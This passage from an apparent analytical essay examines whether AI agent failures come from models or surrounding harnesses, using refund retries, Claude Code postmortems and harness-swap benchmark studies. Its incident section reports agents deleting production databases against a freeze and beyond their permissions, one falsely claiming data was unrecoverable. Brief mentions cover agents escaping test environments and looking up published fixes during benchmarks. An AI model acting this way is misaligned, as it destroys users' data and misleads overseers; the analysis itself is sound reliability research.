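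The essay only partly supports the argument about pipelines. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect their reasoning to apply less strongly to accidents. They also list exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that developers have to decide case by case. The refund agent needs a better model to get the amounts right and a change outside the model to stop the hidden second payment.

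### Whether stronger models will repair the faults

Readers may expect orchestration failures to decline as models improve, because a sufficiently capable model will detect and correct errors. Good evidence supports part of this expectation.

Small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to *s*, assuming that each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never corrects itself. That number is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50 per cent chance of success, it is 34 steps at 98 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Models that correct some of their own mistakes could complete longer tasks.

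Current models also cope well with many visible tool errors. When Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts, login failures and similar errors into tasks run by 15 models, most models' success rates fell only slightly. The same study found only small gains in overall reliability over two years of releases, but that score also covers whether an agent behaves consistently across runs and whether it can predict its own failures.

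Li's results also support them on the fault in the refund example. When an action had taken effect but the confirmation was lost and the model received a timeout, six frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 18 per cent for two weaker models. The frontier models usually looked up what had happened before deciding whether to try again. If the shop's wrapper reports timeouts to the model and the payment service offers an up-to-date list of refunds, buying a better model solves most of the problem.

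A model can correct a fault only if the fault reaches its context in a form it recognises, and some faults look like ordinary data. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values, though the models were older and smaller than today's best. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that 68 contained evidence against the mistake before the end, but agents acted on it in 7. The sample excludes runs in which agents caught the mistake and went on to succeed, so it can't show how often agents overlook such evidence in general. A language model also annotated the runs, without a human check. Stronger models may well improve on these results, since the information they need is already in their context.

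Other faults never reach the context, or reach it too late. If two situations produce the same *c*(*s*ₜ), the context that the harness selects, the model has no basis for acting differently in them, however capable it is. Li turns this observation into a proof. Suppose a refund request times out and the payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys. The request may be lost for good, or it may be delayed and take effect later. Until it takes effect, the timeout and every lookup are identical in both cases. If the request is lost, the agent can complete the refund only by sending a new one. An agent that always does so within some time *T* will also send a new request when the original is only delayed, if the delay is longer than *T* plus any lag in the lookup, and the customer will get two refunds.

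The measurements closely match the proof. When the original request was still on its way, the frontier models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of episodes. They had checked as before, but too early. The rates ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 per cent for Grok 4.7, so the choice of model still mattered. This is compatible with the proof, which covers only agents that insist on completing the task. An agent can instead hand the case to a person, and agents that never sent the request again almost never caused a duplicate.

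The differences between models mostly disappeared when the network delivered a single request twice and the model received an ordinary success message. Eight of the nine models had duplicates in 74 or 75 per cent of episodes, and only the oldest, GPT-4.1, did worse.

Waiting before the check helps if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait brought exactly-once success to 99 per cent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait brought it to only 84 per cent. Idempotency keys worked better and required no wait. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the models attached one in 98 per cent of episodes with no further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. This too is partly a success for the models, but they could use the keys only because Li had changed the services.

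The key still has to stay the same on every attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and the current time interval. Even a retry with identical wording would get a new key if the software recomputed it in the next interval. Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of whatever key the model supplies. In the late-request tests with keys available, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

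A capable model could also list the payments on an order after each refund, without being prompted by an error, and discover that the wrapper had paid twice. This would help the shop recover the money, provided the agent has a tool for reading payments and the wrapper hasn't filtered the list. It would not prevent the second payment, and current models seldom check. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes that produced a duplicate.

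The objection may be most convincing before the agent goes into service. A strong coding model with access to the wrapper's source could find the missing key and add it in minutes, even though the model that later runs inside the wrapper would never detect the fault. The shop would then have used a stronger model to fix the orchestration layer, and the score on the refund model's card would not change.

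## Incident reports from deployed agents

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic published a postmortem on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Its engineers had traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model, one of which was the idle-session bug mentioned above. The API and the inference layer, which runs the models on Anthropic's servers, had no faults. A tester who sent benchmark questions to the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

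### A lower default effort

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and the harness sends it with each request. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen.

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users objected. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company made high effort the default again. Until then, benchmark scores obtained at high effort didn't describe the product most people were using.

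### The idle-session bug

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation history so the model can later see why it made an edit. Processing a long history for every request is expensive, so the API stores input it has already processed, which makes later requests that begin with the same text cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity, the API deletes the stored copy to make room. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* includes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens, the next message alone can use up a significant part of the user's limit.

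On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to reduce this cost. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code would leave the old reasoning out of the request once and then return to sending all of it. The actual sequence was different:

1. The user leaves a session idle for over an hour, and the stored copy expires.
2. The user returns. Claude Code adds an instruction to the request, telling the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. So far everything goes to plan.
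3. Claude Code should now drop the instruction, but it attaches it to every later request until the user closes the program.
4. On each turn the model writes new reasoning and loses the previous block. It can still see its edits and tool calls, but no longer why it made them.
5. If the user sends a message while the model is in the middle of using a tool, that counts as a new turn, and the model loses even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

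Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The fault was in *c*(*s*ₜ), the harness's selection, so the model was responding to a context with pieces missing. The API carried out a valid instruction, much as the payment service does when it pays the second refund.

The bug also had a side effect that was much easier to measure. Removing a block of reasoning changes the text of the next request, so it no longer matches the stored copy and the API has to process more of it from scratch. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints from users who were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Software can count cache misses on every request without anyone judging answer quality, so a chart of them for resumed sessions would probably have exposed the bug within days.

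The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests of small pieces of code, end-to-end tests of the whole product, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The last two are pipeline-level evaluations, yet they also missed the bug. An automated test that finishes in a few minutes never reaches the idle threshold. Staff did leave sessions idle, but two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to detect. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

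It took Anthropic more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the fix came out on 10 April, fifteen days after the faulty change. Engineers then reran the company's code-review tool on that change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This gives some support to the idea that stronger models will repair orchestration layers before release, but it is a single bug that the engineers already knew about. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raised, and a reviewer that finds one real bug among hundreds of false alarms would be much less useful.

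The question has become more pressing since then. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The caching bug arose from the interaction between the harness's handling of context, the API, and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer who knew only one of them was unlikely to notice it.

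### A limit on length

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To keep its output brief, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, the day it released the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and the final reply to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing.

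While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The harm therefore wasn't specific to Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic had written the line for that model.

A drop of this size is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, detecting it would take about 2,900 runs of each version, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The drop could also be due to chance, since anyone who runs many evaluations will see a few of them fall. Anthropic reports neither the number of evaluations nor their size, so the 3 per cent figure is only suggestive. Removing the line was still sensible, because doing so had almost no downside.

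InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced removal. The phrases the user quotes differ from the deleted line, so both accounts may be correct. The user's workaround reportedly improved the output, and InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround addressed five suspected problems at once, so the improvement can't confirm any one of them.

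The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active, so comparing those two weeks with February would have mixed their effects. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, with shallower reasoning. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified. Such records can show that an agent has changed before anyone knows why, but Laurenzo couldn't use them to determine which of the overlapping changes was responsible.

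Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, that every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and that risky changes will reach users gradually. These measures are well suited to catching problems like the length limit, but less suited to catching the caching bug, since Anthropic doesn't mention a test that resumes a session after a long pause.

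### Three faults in the servers

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes faults on the other side of the API, in the infrastructure that runs the models. A company building its own harness can neither see nor change that infrastructure.

| Fault | When | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix released on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
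| A configuration error on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the choice of the next token | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to one million tokens. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

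About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the incident. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because an agent sends so many. If each request independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user who sends 50 has a 33 per cent chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. As a result, some users had no misrouted requests and others got a long run of bad answers, which helps to explain why their reports contradicted one another.

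The compiler bug was harder to reproduce. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which the software sometimes discarded the most probable next token. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Its effects changed with the number of requests a server was handling together, the operations that ran before it, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time, so a successful rerun was weak evidence that the bug was gone.

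Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad response. The evaluations were also noisy, and a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests barely changes an average score. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had reported. The company also had no good way to connect complaints with its recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the routing change made that day.

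Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. These measures may partly explain why the company could immediately rule out the API and the inference layer in 2026. They did not protect against the caching bug, because a healthy server processes a badly trimmed history as reliably as a complete one.

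### Two deleted databases

The faults described so far made agents worse at their work. In other incidents, an agent destroyed data with a single command, and people disagree about whether to blame the model, its permissions or a missing safeguard.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software, when the agent deleted his live database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. The agent told him afterwards that the database could not be rolled back, but this was wrong, and he recovered the data.

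The model did badly here by acting against an explicit instruction and then giving false information about the recovery. But an agent working on a development version should not have been able to delete production data at all, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said. The freeze evidently didn't block the command either, so it worked more like a request to the model than a lock on the database. Replit's remedies were to separate development and production databases automatically, improve the rollback function, and offer a mode in which the agent can only plan. These all change the software around the model, but that doesn't prove the fault lay there, since a company can usually change permissions much faster than it can get a better model.

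According to Fast Company's account, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit could make these changes alone because Lemkin had built the whole app, including the database, on its platform. Responsibility was more divided when PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the harness came from Cursor, and the hosting company Railway stored the data.

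In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes an agent that was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the volume with one request to Railway's API. The volume contained the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. On the Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

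Crane wrote this account before the outcome was known, when his most recent usable backup was three months old. A few days later Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explained for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface.

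The model's part in this was serious. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent used a credential unrelated to its task. Crane says both Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules prohibited destructive commands. The rule the agent quoted afterwards mentions only destructive commands in git, the version-control program, so its intent covers the deletion but its wording does not. Model tests can measure this kind of overstepping, as OpenAI's do. A more cautious model might well have stopped and asked.

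The two companies disagree about permissions. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains. Crane says every Railway token has full powers, and customers can't restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens for a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. However, the project tokens he describes limit only where a token works, not what it can do. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment alone might still have been able to delete the production volume.

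The missing safeguard is the least disputed part of the incident. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its dashboard, so the customer could undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the backups. If an agent makes the same bad decision now, using a token with the same excessive permissions, the customer can undo the deletion. The delay works with any model and doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane also gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision.

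In both cases, the model would have prevented the loss by leaving the database alone, so neither is an orchestration-layer failure like the double refund. The permissions and the missing delay determined how much damage one bad decision could do. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 could have helped estimate how often it makes such decisions, but could not have revealed that PocketOS's token for web domains could delete its database.

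In both incidents, the press quoted the agent's explanation at length. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such statements are weak evidence of a cause because the model produces them afterwards, in reply to a question, from whatever the conversation history contains. They may describe the actions correctly and still give the wrong reason for them, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered. A trace of the steps before the deletion, including what the model read about the volume and the token, would be much better evidence.

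Some destructive errors depend on technical details that have little to do with judgement. SC Media UK reported one in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (a junction is a folder that redirects to another folder). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that agents have also got out of misconfigured test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

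### How far case reports can be generalised

A good postmortem can establish how a failure came about, when it began and ended, and which signals people overlooked. One such case is enough to show that an agent can fail even when its model is sound and its API is healthy. But the shop with the refund agent can't use one case to estimate how often to expect a similar failure.

In its postmortems, Anthropic published the share of requests and of users affected by the 2025 misrouting, but for the 2026 caching bug it didn't publish how many sessions resumed after an idle hour, or how many of those went wrong. Even the 2025 figures describe the reach of a single fault at one company. Estimating how often orchestration layers cause failures would require a count of all failures, with their causes, and of all the runs in which they could have occurred.

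Collections of incidents don't show how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database, a public register, groups similar cases as variants of one incident, so the number of entries doesn't measure frequency. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Those cases might come from a million agent runs or from many billions, and the risk per run would be completely different. Cyera also sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

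Companies also choose which failures to write about. Anthropic published both of its postmortems after weeks of complaints from users, and Railway responded to a post that had spread widely. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the causes in 2026. A failure that nobody notices leads to no complaints and usually no postmortem. If the shop pays some customers twice and they keep quiet, the error may never be recorded publicly. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent silent failures.

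The company that writes the report also decides what it covers. Some readers of the 2026 postmortem suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to save money rather than to reduce waiting times, which outsiders can't check. Others, according to InfoQ, had found that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. The postmortem doesn't mention this. It may be a reasonable design choice, but one of these users pointed out that while a person at the keyboard quickly notices a drop in quality, an automated pipeline may carry on for three more tasks before the problem shows.

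## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model fixed

An incident report can explain one failure, but it can't show how much the harness contributed, because nobody can rerun the same events with a different one. An experiment can measure this by keeping the model and tasks fixed, swapping the harness, and comparing the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results conflict. Some found that the harness matters more than the model, while others found that swapping it changed the scores about as much as running the same harness twice.

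### Large gaps between harnesses

Zhang and colleagues want every published score to name its harness, and they collected cases in which the same model scored very differently in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. On a smaller coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a coding harness and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. For comparison, the top six models on SWE-bench Pro were only 4.9 points apart when all used the standardised harness.

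Many of these figures come from leaderboards and company announcements, where two harnesses can differ in dozens of ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls, shorten the history or check results. The full harness did all three and could also return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5 per cent in the minimal harness and 65.5 per cent in the full one, and the other two models gained 8.5 points each. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5 points. However, the researchers had picked models with similar scores and designed harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so the experiment was likely to find a large harness effect.

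*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses that people actually install. The 274 tasks covered office and software work, such as cleaning sales data and reporting on it, and models got partial credit for each requirement that their finished files met. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose gives the model a shell and a tool for viewing images, but no separate tool for reading text files. Qwen kept trying to call one anyway, while other models read the files through the shell. This can explain only part of the gap, because it happened on 33 of the 261 tasks inspected. In other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never produced the files.

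Harness swaps can also affect customer-facing agents such as the refund agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a small test of three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using its four built-in scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but finished last in another. Each model ran once on 15 tasks in each scaffold, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the noise from single runs was about as large as the effect.

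### Running the same harness again

Most of these comparisons lack reruns, so a gap between two harnesses could be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated some runs with every model, so that they could compare the gaps between harnesses with the variation between reruns. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts, several tools and automatic compaction of the history. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool and never shortens the history.

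The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four of them also attempted 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. For each pair of runs, Liu and Han counted flips, which are tasks that the agent passed in one run and failed in the other. They also measured the overlap between the sets of files the agent edited in each run, with 1 meaning that the sets were identical.

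| What changed between two runs | Tasks that flipped (median, 45 hardest) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Swapping the harness thus changed about as many results as a rerun did, and the agent mostly edited the same files. On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses led with some models and trailed with others, and their averages over all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

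The larger task set allows firmer conclusions. Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve differences to estimate, and for eight of them the 90 per cent confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four were all between OpenCode and another harness on the two Qwen models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although one sends the longest instructions with each request and the other the shortest.

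Liu and Han also showed that a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

A null result on the 45 hardest tasks would have been weak evidence of no difference by itself. Two runs have different outcomes on only about six of those tasks, so the test would miss even a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, so it could still have missed a true gap of 2 or 3 points between two harnesses on one model.

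A second large study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. Between scaffolds, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling's varied by 7.5 points, because it did much worse in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better harness to raise their scores.

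### Splitting a score into its parts

Studies with different models, tasks and harnesses are easier to compare if each divides the variation in its scores in the same way. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a formula for this. Let *y*ₘₕᵣ be the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r*. Then:

*y*ₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

Here μ is the average of all scores. The model effect αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction γₘₕ measures how much better or worse a particular model-harness pair does than these two effects predict. The residual εₘₕᵣ is the difference between one run's score and that pair's average.

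Suppose the shop tests two models in two harnesses, twice each, and gets these percentages of correct refunds:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78, 82 | 70, 74 | 76 |
| Model B | 62, 66 | 62, 66 | 64 |
| Harness's average | 72 | 68 | 70 |

The overall average is 70, so the model effects are +6 and −6 and the harness effects are +2 and −2. These effects predict a score of 70 + 6 + 2 = 78 for model A in harness X. It averages 80, so the interaction is +2. The other three pairs also differ from their predicted scores by 2 points, either above or below. Each run differs from its pair's average by 2 points.

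Each factor's share of the variation comes from squaring its effect and adding up the squares over all eight runs. The model contributes 8 × 6² = 288, and the harness, the interaction and the reruns contribute 8 × 2² = 32 each, for a total of 384. The model therefore accounts for 75 per cent of the variation and each of the others for about 8 per cent. The interaction is what matters in practice for the shop, because harness X's average advantage of 4 points is 8 points with model A and zero with model B.

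Chance also affects the other three parts. If X and Y were identical copies of the same software, their averages would still differ slightly, and the formula would give the harness a small share. With only one run per pair, the interaction can't be separated from chance variation.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to five open-weight models in five harnesses, with three runs of 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, the harness for 12, their interaction for 12 and reruns for 18. The shares depended heavily on the task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40 per cent. On data workflows such as screening patients for clinical trials, agents rarely succeeded, and reruns alone accounted for 40 per cent.

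Dan and colleagues report much smaller shares: 2.7 per cent for the model, 0.3 for the scaffold and 0.4 for the interaction. They divided up the variation in individual passes and failures, most of which comes from differences between tasks and from chance, so even a useful improvement accounts for a tiny share. The model's 2.7 per cent corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the average scores of the best and worst models, and the scaffold's 0.3 per cent to a gap of 3 points between those of the best and worst scaffolds.

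To make the studies comparable, the next table leaves out the shares for tasks and reruns and scales the rest to total 100 per cent. The shares for Zhang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues come from applying the formula to their published averages, so their interaction column includes some chance variation.

| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
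| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The same, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| The same, without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues, five models | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |

The three rows for Harness-Bench use the same harnesses, tasks and runs. Removing one weak model, Gemma, lowers the share of variation explained by the model from 71 to 31 per cent, because the remaining eight models are so alike. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and the Harness-Bench figures partly support that limited claim. A team choosing among several leading models may well find that the harness makes at least as much difference as the model. If the team is also considering a much cheaper and weaker model, the choice of model will probably matter more.

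### Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

People mostly use benchmark scores to rank models, and a scaffold that adds five points to every model leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if a scaffold helps some models more than others, which is an interaction between model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this is likely to be a problem on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 runs of individual tasks.

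The reliability measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The same leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems very reliably while being a poor guide to which model is better.

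Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Let σ²_M be the variance of lasting differences between models, σ²_MA the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and *n* the number of scaffolds tested. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking approaches:

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / *n*)

Only a larger *n* reduces the interaction term. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain on any of the nine benchmarks would have been about 0.10.

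Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would match under two randomly chosen scaffolds. The values ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

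These results seem to contradict Liu and Han's in one respect. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds vary more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins and found none. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs; the same harness won both times in 5, and the winner changed in 7. But 12 cases from two models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The leaderboard also includes both general-purpose and specialised scaffolds, which probably differ more than Liu and Han's three mature coding products do.

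### Chance, adapters and computing resources

The flip rate gives a rough idea of how much of a reported gap could be chance. If a share *f* of tasks flips between two identical runs, the average score of one run on *n* tasks has a standard deviation of √(*f* / 2*n*). For Liu and Han's flip rate of 13 per cent and Harness-Bench's 274 tasks, this is about 1.5 points. Seven identical harnesses, run once each, would typically show a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst. The noise in Harness-Bench may be somewhat smaller, because its tasks are different and agents get partial credit. Even so, chance could explain much of a 5-point gap, but probably not a 9-point gap.

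Testers also have to write an adapter that connects each harness to the benchmark, and some adapters are better than others. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. That 54-point difference, which came from the adapter, is larger than almost any gap between harnesses in the literature. In their own study, OpenCode tries to download its search program when it first needs it, which fails in a test environment without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance and reported the unmodified version separately. On the hardest tasks, one model's pass rate was 11 points lower without the program, but 45 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

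Internet access can affect scores more than the harness does. In early runs with a connection, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96 per cent of the attempts in which they found the fix, compared with 71 per cent when they never used the network. If one harness had allowed web access and another had not, the difference in scores would mostly have reflected the opportunity to cheat. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all connections except the one to the model.

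The machines that run the tests also affect scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same model and harness but different amounts of computing resources. The setup with the most resources scored 6 points higher than the one with the fewest. Many published differences between harnesses are about that large, and a reader couldn't detect the effect from the score alone. Dan and colleagues traced 13 failures to a similar cause. Two of their scaffolds included a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used. When an agent rebuilt part of the software with the scaffold's version, the grader crashed and recorded a failure.

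### A pairing that loses answers

Some harness effects remain after reruns and careful setup. The best documented is the lower solve rate of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode. On Liu and Han's larger task set, the model solved 70.1 per cent of tasks in OpenCode, 78.2 per cent in Claude Code and 79.3 per cent in mini-SWE-agent.

The traces suggest that OpenCode's handling of long responses was a cause. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens, and Qwen sometimes reached the limit while it was still reasoning. OpenCode didn't ask it to continue, so the run usually ended there. This happened in 34 runs, of which 33 failed, and in 32 the agent hadn't changed any files. Claude Code cut Qwen off in 52 runs, but it nearly always sent a message asking Qwen to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen never reached the limit.

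This is an interaction failure because it requires both a model that writes very long responses and a harness that doesn't resume them. The related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had no such failures in OpenCode on the same tasks.

Liu and Han tested the explanation in two ways. First, they raised the limit on the 73 tasks where a cut-off had ended at least one OpenCode run, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Second, they added Claude Code's message to OpenCode and reran 41 tasks that had failed with a cut-off or with no files changed. The average pass rate was 63 per cent with the message and 58 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. Even with nothing changed, OpenCode solved most of these previously failed tasks on a rerun. Whether Qwen hits the limit on a given task is largely luck, so a tester who applied a useless fix to those failures would also have seen a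 large improvement.

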